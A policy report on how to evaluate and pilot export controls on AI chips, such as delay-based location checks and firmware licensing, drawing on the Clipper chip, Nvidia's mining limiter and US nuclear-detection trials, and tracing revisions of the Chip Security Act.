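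Once somebody publishes or sells a working attack, later attackers can avoid the one-time cost and pay only to repeat it. Evaluators should therefore report the cost for both the first attacker and the thousandth.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie concedes that firmware licensing could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure. The thousands of security blocks in his off-switch should make the attack harder to repeat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) makes a similar argument for software location checks. It concedes that they are easier to fool than checks built into tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument holds if the smuggler has to repeat the work for each chip, but not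 if one trick works for a whole building. The foundation also reports that a small team of generalist software engineers built the H100 prototype in a few weeks, which is good evidence that a location check is cheap to build but not evidence of how hard it is to defeat.

### Repair and retest

Somebody will probably find a flaw in any control that millions of chips use, so the evaluation should also measure how long a repair takes to reach the chips in use, not just how long the manufacturer takes to publish it. Honest owners may take months to install an update, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

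CNAS proposes a security module that would prevent a chip from running without valid, up-to-date firmware, so users would have to install repairs. But the module could then stop chips even when the control it protects was only meant to report. A regulator who wants quick repairs may therefore end up with a more dangerous control than it intended.

A flaw in a chip's circuits lasts as long as the chip. O'Gara and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the short working lives of AI chips, which they put at about three years, with upgrades perhaps every two. If each generation fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to find new ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, worries about older chips that stay in service with known weaknesses. Many older chips will probably stay in service while chips are scarce.

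After a repair or an ordinary update, testers should attack the complete control again, including the parts that did not change. A driver update unrelated to location can still accidentally disable a location check, and something similar happened to Nvidia in 2021.

### Tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-proof measure as one that defeats every relevant attacker, and a tamper-evident measure as one that only has to let an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply. The tamper-proof standard is extremely hard to meet when the relevant attackers include states, because the designer has to anticipate everything a national laboratory can do.

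Ansari argues that tamper-evidence is the right standard. A state can alter the circuits of a few chips, but it would have to work on them one at a time, so altering thousands is economically implausible even for a very capable state. Protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals. Against states, it is enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in much the same way. It cannot stop a government from diverting nuclear material, but it can make the government expect to be caught.

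Sampling statistics support this argument. Suppose a state has declared 10,000 chips and tampers with 2,000 of them to train a secret model. An inspector who examines 20 chips at random has about a 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the state tampers with only 50, a sample of 300 has just a 78% chance of including one, but 50 chips are not much use for training a leading model. Both figures assume that the inspector would recognise tampering in any chip he examines, which testers would have to establish separately.

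The idea has also become more popular among designers. The 2024 FlexHEG memo called for a tamper-proof chassis, while *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure first among its future projects.

Tamper-evidence, however, is useless without inspections, and inspectors will never see a chip that has disappeared into China. It is therefore much better suited to a treaty, or to a known data centre operator with something to lose, than to a shell company. A seal also can't reveal tampering that happened before it was applied. Ansari considers this earlier tampering the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture would affect an entire production run.

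### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen to them. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, every encrypted communication began with a copy of its own key, encrypted with another key that the government knew (Matt Blaze, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011).

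The cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so the government let five outside experts examine it. In July 1993 they reported that they had found no significant weakness. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) added that the cipher was only one component of a large system and that the security of the calls depended on all of it. The experts therefore extended their review to other components.

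The trouble did come from the rest of the system. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a flaw in the escrow arrangement let people use Clipper's strong encryption while denying the government access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes this as unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is misleading because the flaw mainly helped users shut the government out and did not let strangers listen in. This makes it an even closer parallel to a hardware control that its owner evades.

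Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, thinks the press made too much of the flaw. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes him stressing that exploiting it took considerable effort. That is a fair point, since a flaw that only an expert can exploit may not matter when the attacker is an ordinary criminal. But before the government adopted the design, an evaluation should have estimated how much time and money an attack would take, and how much of that effort the next person could skip.

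There was also little demand for Clipper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that only one commercial phone ever contained the chip and that the scheme lost support in the Clinton administration and Congress. It had ended by 1996. Blaze's discovery contributed by making the government's assurances much harder to believe, but civil liberties groups and much of the industry had opposed the chip from the start.

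### Nvidia's mining limit, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up cards that gamers wanted. Nvidia said the driver (the software through which a computer operates the card), the chip and the firmware all checked one another, so the limit did not depend on the driver alone.

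Less than three weeks later, Nvidia itself accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May 2021 Nvidia introduced a revised limit and extended it to several other cards. By August, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022 the software reached 100%, a little over 14 months after the first card went on sale. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, so the limit needed to last less than 19 months.

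Most miners did none of this work. They downloaded new software, so defeating the limit on one more card cost almost nothing. They were in the same position as the thousandth attacker in the arithmetic above. The limit also had to recognise one kind of computation among many, just as an AI workload classifier would.

The comparison has limits. Anyone could buy a gaming card and experiment with it at home, while fewer people own AI chips and an exporter usually knows who bought them. But the profit from defeating a control on a single AI chip may be many times the price of a gaming card. Nvidia's limit also held miners back for months. A regulator that only needs a delay may accept a control that will eventually fail, but it should say so and plan for the failure.

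### What a control can do to lawful users

A control can resist smugglers and still create security weaknesses for other users. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that American agencies, armed forces and companies use the same chips as foreign buyers, so an intruder who exploited the location mechanism could learn where their most sensitive systems are. It also fears that attackers could use the mechanism to disable the chips, which could endanger lives if a hospital or power grid depended on them and had no backup. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports similar concerns about chips that "call home". These objections concern the version of the bill that Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced.

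According to CSIS, supporters reply that a location check neither collects user data nor changes a chip's performance. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the Act does not call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. These claims are correct for a delay-based check, because the exchange between the landmark and the chip does not read workloads and cannot stop the chip.

The reply settles what the check is meant to do, but the critics also worry that an intruder could misuse it. Firmware has great power over a chip, so a mistake in even a harmless piece of firmware can be dangerous. The owner must also open the data centre's firewall to the landmarks. Even a correct attestation may reveal which version of the software a chip runs, and thus whether it has a known flaw. Independent testers can examine these risks by recording every message that leaves the machine, trying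 to take control of the firmware through the request, and checking that the code can access only the memory it needs. Passing these tests would answer most of the critics' security objections to a delay-based check.

Controls on workloads pose a harder problem because they must collect information about what the user is computing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could tell AI developers about their rivals' breakthroughs and make them race harder, and that even the fear of leaks might have this effect. Leaks could harm military and government users even more. An agency that gathered such reports in one place would also be an attractive target for spies. O'Gara and colleagues would limit the damage by monitoring only the most powerful systems and exempting some chips, including those for gaming. Ansari mentions cryptographic methods that reveal less, but accepts that perfect privacy and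 perfect verification are in tension.

Compulsory online checks would also be a problem for isolated data centres. Some AI developers disconnect their most sensitive machines from the internet to protect their models from theft. An online check would force them to reconnect these machines, so the law might prevent some smuggling while making models easier to steal. Physical audits can verify a chip's location without a connection. An operating licence could also work offline if someone carried the signed file into the building, but the operator would have to do this on time for every renewal.

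Licensing creates a danger that reporting does not, because chips stop working if a license renewal fails to arrive. A similar failure occurred in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for most of a day for about 32 million people who used the British operator O2's network. Nobody had attacked the network, and the equipment was otherwise in working order.

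The harm from a failed licence server would depend largely on how early chips renew their licences. Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each chip tries to renew only on the last day. A one-day failure would stop about 3,300 chips, and the total loss would be greater because one stopped chip can interrupt a training run on thousands of others. If the chips tried to renew a week before expiry, the same failure would stop none of them.

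Longer licences protect lawful users, but they also let a stolen chip run for longer. A smuggler who can run a chip for 30 days gets less than 3% of a three-year working life, so a regulator could make licences fairly long without helping smugglers much.

Tamper-respondent enclosures, which erase keys or destroy the chip when they detect an intrusion, can also trigger falsely. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false alert rate that looks tiny for one chip can be a serious problem in a large cluster. If each enclosure triggered falsely once in 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 100 false triggers a year. Staff at the Illinois supercomputing centre replaced 0.45% of GPUs a year, which would be 45 chips in a cluster of that size. If every false trigger destroyed its chip, the enclosures would destroy more than twice that number. Sealed enclosures would also keep technicians from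 making simple repairs.

### Why stopping a chip needs stronger proof

Officials can investigate a false location report before acting on it, but a failed licensing system can immediately shut down lawful chips, perhaps for many customers at the same time.

The worst case is theft of the keys that sign licences or firmware. A thief could keep smuggled chips running with forged licences or, if the design accepts remote commands, stop lawful ones. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, stole internal data and demanded that the company remove the mining limit. The group published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. The limit had given criminals a new demand to make of the company. Control over whether the world's AI chips run would be far more valuable to them, and foreign governments would want it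 too.

Testing more chips does little to rule out such failures. If 3,000 chips run for a year without a wrongful stop, that suggests the individual chips are reliable, but they may all have used one licence server, which has been tested for only one year. Being 95% confident that a server has less than a 1% chance of failing in any year would take about 300 server-years without a failure, more than any realistic trial will provide.

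A reporting control can enter limited use once independent testers have attacked it, measured what it exposes and estimated the cost of fooling it. A control that can stop chips needs the same testing and should also survive failures that testers cause deliberately. They should shut down the licence server, let certificates expire, revoke a signing key as if it had been stolen, and confirm that lawful chips keep running long enough for people to fix each failure.

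## Designing a pilot that can show failure

A pilot is a limited, time-bound use of a control in real conditions, with measurements and a decision rule fixed in advance. Laboratory and attack tests should come first, because a check that an engineer can defeat in an afternoon is not worth installing in working data centres. The pilot then shows how the check performs when ordinary staff use it on real networks. The decision rule sets how many failures would be too many, which distinguishes a pilot from a demonstration such as the one on the H100.

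### The question and the stopping rule

A pilot needs specific criteria that the control could fail to meet, because almost any check works some of the time. For a delay-based location check in South-East Asia, the criteria could be that it reports more than 90% of the chips that leave their authorised country, each within 14 days of the move, and wrongly flags no more than 0.5% of lawful chips over six months. The regulator would choose the figures according to what happens after an alarm.

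Five measures would cover most of what a legislator needs to know. The limits in this table are invented, but a real pilot should publish its own before it starts.

| Measure | What to count | Result that would fail the control |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Secretly moved chips that the check does not report within 14 days | More than 4 in 100 moves |
| False alarms | Lawful chips that the check flags, including broken ones that fall silent | More than 0.5% in six months |
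| Downtime | Computing time lost to the firmware, the check or an investigation | Any lawful chip stopped by the check itself |
| Cost per chip | Landmarks, software, staff and investigations, divided by the chips covered | More than $50 a year |
| Time to resolve an alarm | Days from the alarm to a finding, including alarms still open | More than a tenth still open after 30 days |

Investigations can add a lot to the cost per chip. Suppose a check on a million chips raises 5,000 false alarms a year that cost $2,000 each to investigate. That adds $10 per chip to the landmark network's highest estimated cost of $12.50. Investigators can also fall behind. If a check raises 15 alarms a week and they can close 10, 260 alarms will be waiting after a year.

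Some results should end the pilot immediately. If a check that is only meant to report ever stops a lawful chip, it has done something its designers said it could not do, and the pilot should end even if the average number of lost hours is low.

The pilot's limits have to be set before the results are in, because by the end the manufacturer has spent money, officials have made promises, and a false alarm rate of 3% can start to look acceptable. Setting the limits early also protects the control from opponents who might otherwise demand a perfect score after it has passed.

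### Sites, comparison group and referee

The organisers should draw the sites at random from BIS's licence records, with places reserved for hard cases such as data centres with indirect internet routes, small resellers and buildings with no outside connection. If they handpick the sites, they will tend to choose ones where installation is easy.

The pilot should compare the new check with BIS's current reliance on documents and occasional inspections. Both methods can run at the same sites, with inspectors visiting a random sample of buildings whether or not the check has raised an alarm. If the new check costs $5 million a year, a fair comparison also requires the regulator to ask what another $5 million of inspections would have found.

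It is much harder to learn whether a check deters smuggling. In principle, BIS could assign the check to some buyers at random, leave the others with ordinary paperwork, and inspect both groups equally. But if 1% of buyers divert chips and the check halves that share, the pilot would need about 4,700 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many buyers in the region. A pilot can measure detection, false alarms and cost fairly well, but it will probably provide little evidence of how much diversion the check prevents.

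Avellar and Grunewald consider having BIS, the exporters or accredited outside auditors carry out checks on exported chips. A pilot could use all three. The manufacturer would supply the check, BIS would handle the alarms as it would under a real requirement, and an auditor would set the tests and record the results. IAPS urges chip companies to start experimenting on their own initiative, which is a good way to get a working product. But a chip company should not evaluate a check that its own sales may depend on.

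### Moving chips without warning

Real diversion is rare and the people responsible hide it, so a pilot that waits for it could run for a year without learning the miss rate. In a seeded test, the evaluators create the violations themselves. They move chips with permission, but without telling the people who operate the check. A test could go like this:

1. The auditor finds owners who will lend chips and gets BIS's permission for the moves.
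2. A random draw selects the chips, dates and destinations. The auditor keeps the list from everyone who operates the check.
3. The auditor moves some chips to another country. It also unplugs others and reinstalls them at the same address, because otherwise the operators could treat every interruption as a test.
4. Some of the moved chips answer the landmark servers honestly, some stay silent, and some use the best trick that the attack testers found.
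5. The operators work as usual, and a move counts as detected only if they report it within the time limit.
6. The auditor compares the alarms with the list and publishes every result.

One senior official at BIS should hold a copy of the list, so that nobody prosecutes a cooperative owner for taking part in a test. The same scoring rule must also apply to every chip that stops replying. If the operators get credit for reporting a moved chip that goes silent, reporting a lawful chip that has broken down must count as a false alarm.

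To avoid sending restricted chips to Shanghai, the auditor could have the check treat Taiwan, for example, as off limits and move chips there from Malaysia. That test would leave out the peculiarities of mainland Chinese networks. To include them without exporting anything, the auditor could use an ordinary server in Shanghai with a test identity in place of a diverted chip. This substitution works because the delay depends mostly on the route and much less on the processor.

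### How many trials are enough

Suppose the check detects every chip the auditor moves. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

No misses in 30 trials puts the miss rate below about 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss, far more than a demonstration on a handful of chips provides.

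A rule that allows no misses is harsh, however. A check with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would have a 78% chance of missing at least one chip in 300 trials. The regulator can allow for bad luck by permitting a miss or two and running more trials. Supporting the same claim takes about 475 trials with one miss and about 630 with two. The invented limit of four misses in 100 moves works the same way for a claim of under 10%. A check with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 2% of the time.

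The trials have to be independent, so the moves have to differ in origin, destination and method. If the auditor puts 300 chips in one crate and flies them to Taipei, that is close to a single trial, because the chips share a building, a carrier and a route. Even a server with eight chips should count as one trial.

The same problem affects false alarms, since chips at one site tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a within-site correlation, which is 0 if the chips fail independently and 1 if they all give the same result. For *N* chips in groups of *m*, with correlation *r*:

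equivalent number of independent chips = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 100,000 chips in groups of 500 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 250.5, so the pilot gives as much information as about 400 independent chips. The next table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and varies how the chips are arranged.

| Sites | Chips per site | Total chips | Equivalent independent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
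| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 399 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 392 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,980 |

If the correlation between chips at the same site is 0.5, each site counts as about two independent chips, however many it contains. A pilot with 200 sites would therefore lose almost no information if it used nine tenths fewer chips, but putting all 100,000 chips in ten large data centres would ruin it, because they would count as only about 20 independent chips. By the 3/*n* rule, which is only approximate here, 200 sites (equivalent to 400 independent chips) with no false alarms would put the false alarm rate below about 0.75%. Getting below 0.5% would take about 300 sites. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the pilot should report the actual figure so that later trials can be the right size.

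### Why volunteers mislead

Companies that smuggle chips are unlikely to volunteer for a pilot of anti-smuggling controls. Suppose 1,000 companies buy chips and 20 of them divert some. If 200 honest companies join the pilot, the check can work perfectly on all of them without showing whether it would catch the 20. Seeded tests, in which an auditor acts as a smuggler, help with this, but the auditor may be less inventive than someone with millions of dollars at stake.

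Relying on volunteers probably also makes false alarms look rarer, because volunteers are more likely to have capable engineers, good network connections and up-to-date firmware. If a fifth of owners volunteer, all owners have the same number of chips, and the check wrongly flags 0.5% of volunteers' chips and 3% of everyone else's, the true rate is 2.5%, five times the pilot's figure. Data from an opt-in service such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would have the same weakness.

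BIS could reduce the problem by making participation a condition of a random sample of new export licences. Some buyers would withdraw their applications or drop out during the pilot. The pilot's results should include how many did, since they may be the buyers who matter most. Those who stay will still know they are being watched. A long pilot with unannounced visits should weaken the effect on their behaviour, but no pilot can remove it.

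### Container scanning at foreign ports, 2007 to 2012

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a trial that suffered badly from its choice of sites. In 2006 Congress ordered a pilot, called the Secure Freight Initiative, at three foreign ports to test whether it was feasible to scan every container bound for the United States for nuclear material before loading. In August 2007, two months before the scanning began, Congress passed another law requiring scanning at every foreign port by July 2012. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009), customs officials said the pilot then stopped being a test of feasibility and became the first phase of the requirement.

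Each container was supposed to pass through a radiation detector and an X-ray or gamma-ray imaging machine, which took three to five minutes on average. The three original ports were Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortes in Honduras and Southampton in Britain. Customs also wanted to try larger and more complicated ports, and scanning took place at Hong Kong and Busan as well.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Average share scanned for radiation |
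|---|---|---|
| Qasim | 29,191 | 85% |
| Puerto Cortes | 188,438 | 76% |
| Southampton | 20,687 | 54% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |
| Busan | 720,582 | 5% |

The simple average of the five rates is about 45%, but weighted by each port's 2008 traffic, the rates imply that the trial covered only about 13% of the containers. The three smaller ports together shipped 2.4% of all US-bound containers, so even complete success there would have been weak evidence about the rest of the world.

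The figures at the large ports were low partly because of the terms on which the ports took part. Hong Kong offered one of its nine terminals for 16 months, and Busan offered one of eight. Drivers and port workers worried about radiation from the imaging machines, so both ports made passage through them voluntary. Singapore withdrew before scanning started. Salalah in Oman postponed its trial because its managers had reasonable concerns about the scope, the timetable and the criteria for success.

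Other difficulties were physical. At Southampton, containers that arrived by rail had to be put on trucks to go through the scanners. This cost about $60 per container, and the terminal operator stopped paying for it in April 2008. Containers transferred from one ship to another were even harder to scan, because they may be accessible only briefly. They made up about half of Hong Kong's US-bound traffic and 87% of Singapore's.

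By June 2009 the government had spent about $100 million but had produced neither the feasibility analysis that the 2006 law required nor a cost-benefit comparison. Neither law specified who should pay for scanning at the hundreds of remaining ports. The Department of Homeland Security planned to grant every foreign port an extension. In 2012 GAO reported that customs had cut the programme from six ports to one and that the feasibility of scanning everything "remains unproven".

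The trial showed that American officers could inspect scans remotely, and it identified the transfer of containers between ships as a major obstacle. But Congress had already fixed the deadline, so no result could have been a reason to stop. A location requirement could repeat this mistake, since the May 2025 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed 180 days from enactment.

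### Radiation monitors at American ports, 2005 to 2011

The Department of Homeland Security had more success in stopping a product that did not work, although its early tests were poor. American ports screened trucks and containers with monitors that detect radiation but cannot identify its source, so harmless goods such as cat litter and granite set them off. Officers then had to reinspect the cargo with a second monitor and a handheld detector. The department wanted to replace many of the monitors with an advanced model designed to distinguish harmless material from a threat, at a total cost of $2 billion to $3 billion. GAO estimated that each new monitor would cost about $822,000 over its life, compared with $308,000 for the old type. Congress refused to fund full production until the department certified "a significant increase in operational effectiveness".

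The department's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tested the new monitors in Nevada in February and March 2007. Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the test methods were biased. Before the formal tests, the office had held rehearsals with almost all the same materials and let the manufacturers adjust their systems to recognise them. Energy Department experts had asked for more challenging masking materials, harmless radioactive goods that can hide a nuclear source. The office refused because it could not obtain them before the certification deadline in June. It also put the old equipment at a disadvantage by leaving out the step in which officers send unclear handheld readings to specialists.

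Sandia National Laboratories, which ran separate blind tests, disagreed about the bias. It saw no sign that anyone had manipulated the monitors' performance, and found the reported results consistent with the data. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2008) replied that GAO objected to the methods, which Sandia's defense of the data did not address. GAO had the better argument, because if students see the questions before an exam, even an honest record of their marks overstates what they know. Aloise and Rhodes also pointed out that the blind tests were not entirely blind, because some of the nuclear materials in them were also used to calibrate the monitors each day.

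The office had run another series of tests to improve the software, with only one to ten runs per scenario. In its plan, the office said that these tests would not support the production decision, but it later changed its mind. GAO showed that one monitor's 50% success rate in identifying a material was compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 85%, and that five successes in five runs meant only that the true rate was at least about 60%. (The formula used above gives 55% at 95% confidence and 63% at 90%.) The office also described the three manufacturers' monitors as "statistically indistinguishable". This did not show that they performed equally well, because even large differences could have gone unnoticed with so few runs.

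The next round was much better. In July 2008 the department fixed six criteria for certification. One required the new monitors to refer at least 80% fewer trucks for a second inspection when their only radioactive cargo was harmless. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) found that the office had kept the manufacturers out of the 2008 performance tests and held no rehearsals with the threat objects. Customs, which would have to use the machines, had the final say on how serious each fault was. A monitor could not advance with any critical or severe fault, or with more than 10 faults that needed a work-around.

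The criteria still favoured the equipment in one respect, because they assumed that smugglers would shield certain nuclear materials only lightly. Officials based this assumption on what the old monitors could detect rather than what smugglers could do. The new monitors outperformed the old ones at about the assumed level of shielding, but had difficulty once it was somewhat thicker. A chip pilot would make the same mistake if it tested a location check only against the tricks the check was built to defeat.

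Customs then ran the new monitors alongside the old ones at border crossings in Detroit and Laredo and at seaports in Long Beach and New York. It suspended the first field test in February 2009, after about two weeks, because the new monitors referred more cargo for a second inspection than the old ones did. The office raised the alarm thresholds and tried again that summer. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) reports that referrals were then about 70% lower than with the old monitors, short of the required 80% reduction. Most of the remaining referrals were false alarms for nuclear weapons material, the most disruptive kind because officers had to search the cargo thoroughly. In one failure, a monitor shut down without alerting the officer. The old monitors were still running beside it, so no cargo entered the country unscreened.

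Raising the thresholds may have let more real threats through. GAO had warned in 2009 that changes made to reduce referrals could also affect the detection of real threats. Similarly, the operators of a location check can reduce false alarms by accepting slower replies, but they may then miss more diverted chips. If the supplier changes the allowed reply time during a pilot, the auditor should measure both error rates again. Otherwise the supplier could report the miss rate of a strict check and the false alarm rate of a lenient one.

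After the second field test, the department no longer considered the monitors for first inspections, only for second inspections. In the last field test, in late 2010, the monitors failed 6 of 10 criteria. They sometimes did not switch on in the morning, and their false alarms held up so much traffic that customs had to suspend testing. According to GAO, the department had spent more than $200 million by the time it ended the programme in July 2011. Full deployment would have cost at least ten times as much. Government Executive (2011) reported that the 13 monitors already built would collect data to help define the requirements for a future design.

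Even this decision rested partly on weak evidence. Officials said they had rejected the monitors for second inspections because trucks could not keep to an average of 2 miles per hour, but GAO found that the office had no data to support this. The office and customs later listed 32 lessons, including to move to the next phase when the equipment has met the criteria for the current one, regardless of the date, and to avoid believing in a programme so strongly that early signs of trouble go unnoticed. But the underlying problem persisted. HSToday reports that customs officials objected to prototypes of later replacement monitors because the prototypes had a higher nuisance alarm rate than the units in service.

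### How far the comparison with chips holds

All these systems look for rare violations among a great deal of lawful trade, so false alarms can take up most of the staff's time. Officials also wanted results by a fixed date, and suppliers had money at stake. American officials needed the cooperation of foreign ports, as they would need that of foreign data centres. Hong Kong's port officials saw no benefit to their own security from the scanning, and a data centre operator in Johor may feel the same about location checks. But chip manufacturers can make participation a condition of sale, which gives the United States more leverage over a data centre than customs had over a port's daily operations.

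Software location checks on chips avoid many of the physical problems at the ports. A landmark server can time a chip's reply without anyone handling the chip, so a check need not cause queues or require space for large scanners. Low coverage in the container trial is therefore poor evidence that software checks would reach few chips. It is better evidence about physical inspections, which, like port scanning, need people, access and time on site.

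Seeded tests are also easier to run with chips. Officials could not put nuclear weapons material into cargo at working ports, so the field tests could measure false alarms but not misses. They had to measure misses in Nevada, and could supplement those tests with simulations that added threat signatures to records of about 7,000 real containers. AI chips are not dangerous to move, so a chip pilot can measure both error rates at the same sites and on the same networks.

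Chips are harder in another respect, because a chip smuggler owns the device that has to report on him, whereas a nuclear smuggler drives past a monitor that belongs to the government. A chip control that passed a field trial as good as the 2009 one would therefore still need the attack tests, and would need them again after people outside the pilot had had time to study it.

The standard for success should differ too. The new radiation monitors had to outperform equipment that already screened nearly all trucks and seaport containers, and a single missed weapon could have destroyed a city. BIS has only documents and occasional inspections to locate exported chips, and one missed chip does little harm. A 10% miss rate would be unacceptable in a nuclear detector, but a location check with that rate could be a great improvement on what BIS has now.

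## Introducing a requirement in stages

A check that works on 10,000 chips may fail on a million. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of lawful chips each year, it raises about 50 false alarms among 10,000 chips and 5,000 among a million. A team that closes ten alarms a week can keep up only with the 50. In a staged introduction, the regulator extends a requirement by chip, region or user, and reviews the results before each new step. Unlike a pilot, which ends on a fixed date, each step stays in force until somebody changes it.

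### The parts of a staged introduction

The order in which a requirement covers regions matters because smugglers favour certain places. Suppose they divert 5% of the 100,000 chips in one high-risk region and 0.1% of the 900,000 chips elsewhere. Suppose also that the check detects 90% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5% of lawful ones.

| Where the check applies | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
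|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk region | 4,500 | 475 | 90% |
| Everywhere else | 810 | 4,496 | 15% |

If the regulator started in the high-risk region, it would get 85% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones. But the riskiest places may also be the hardest to measure, since nobody has published error rates for signal timing in Malaysia or Indonesia. Smugglers could also start buying through a neighbouring country, so the first step should cover several neighbouring countries.

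A regulator can also start with particular users or chips. It might cover small cloud companies and resellers before the large American cloud providers, which have auditors and a reputation to lose. It might cover the newest chips before older ones that cannot sign a reply. But if the first step covers only the newest chips of the smallest companies in one country, it may include too few chips for the regulator to learn anything.

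A review point is a date by which a named official must examine the results and decide whether to extend the requirement, hold it where it is or withdraw it. The law should specify what happens if the official does nothing. If the requirement then extends automatically, a busy agency will let it extend on weak evidence. If it lapses automatically, opponents can end it by delaying the results. For a control that only reports, holding is probably the best default, because the evidence keeps coming in and no new users have to comply. A control that can stop chips should lapse unless someone renews it.

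The criteria for moving to the next stage can use the same measures as a pilot, but they need absolute numbers as well as rates. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% a year, 104,000 chips would produce 520 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Before extending the check to a million chips, the regulator would need about ten times as many investigators or a tenth of the false alarm rate. The regulator also needs separate figures for each region.

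Owners who cannot comply, such as a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet, can be given waivers. Smugglers will apply for waivers too, so each one should expire after a fixed period and require a substitute, such as an inspection. The regulator should also publish how many it grants. If a fifth of owners in a region need waivers from a location check, the check is not ready for use there.

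To withdraw the requirement, officials need authority to suspend it without waiting for Congress, and the manufacturer needs an update that removes the control without damaging anything else. The manufacturer should test that update before the first step begins.

### Why software and circuits need different schedules

Software can go through several steps in a year. If a review finds a fault, the manufacturer can send out a correction before the next step.

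A circuit can only be added in a new generation of chips. Suppose a manufacturer releases a new generation every two years and its engineers finalise each design a year before release. If a finding reaches them just after they finalise a design, chips that reflect it won't go on sale for about three years. Officials who want to require a circuit therefore need their evidence before the engineers finalise the design.

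A new circuit also does not cover chips already in use. The next table assumes that exports stay constant, chips work for four years, software takes one year to prepare and a circuit takes three.

| End of year | Software on existing and new chips | Software on new exports only | Circuit in new exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

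An update to existing chips would not reach all of them, since some lack the necessary security features and some owners will not install it. A requirement that applies only to new chips covers a larger share when exports are growing. If exports grew by half every year, it would cover 69% of working chips after two years in force, compared with 50% if exports stayed flat.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to June 2026

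Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips and a year to study further mechanisms. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, contains a later version that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

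| | House bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether the chip has gone to a country of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits the recommendations of an earlier assessment |
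| What companies report to BIS | Credible information that a chip has moved, changed user or suffered tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has stayed out of countries of concern, after reasonable time for repair | The same, but Commerce may omit this duty |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Adoption of those mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

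Most of the softening came early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, already had the one-year deadline and alternatives to signal checks. Rehman assumes industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits technical help from the Trump administration and "industry feedback", which is consistent with Rehman's assumption but doesn't prove it.

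The June amendment lets Commerce accept four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic written assurances from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that every chip is accounted for;
- a delay-based location check;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not reached a country of concern.

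A large American cloud company could therefore comply without any signal checks. Supporters sometimes describe a stricter rule. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing its destination country. Commerce could write such a rule, but the June text does not require it to.

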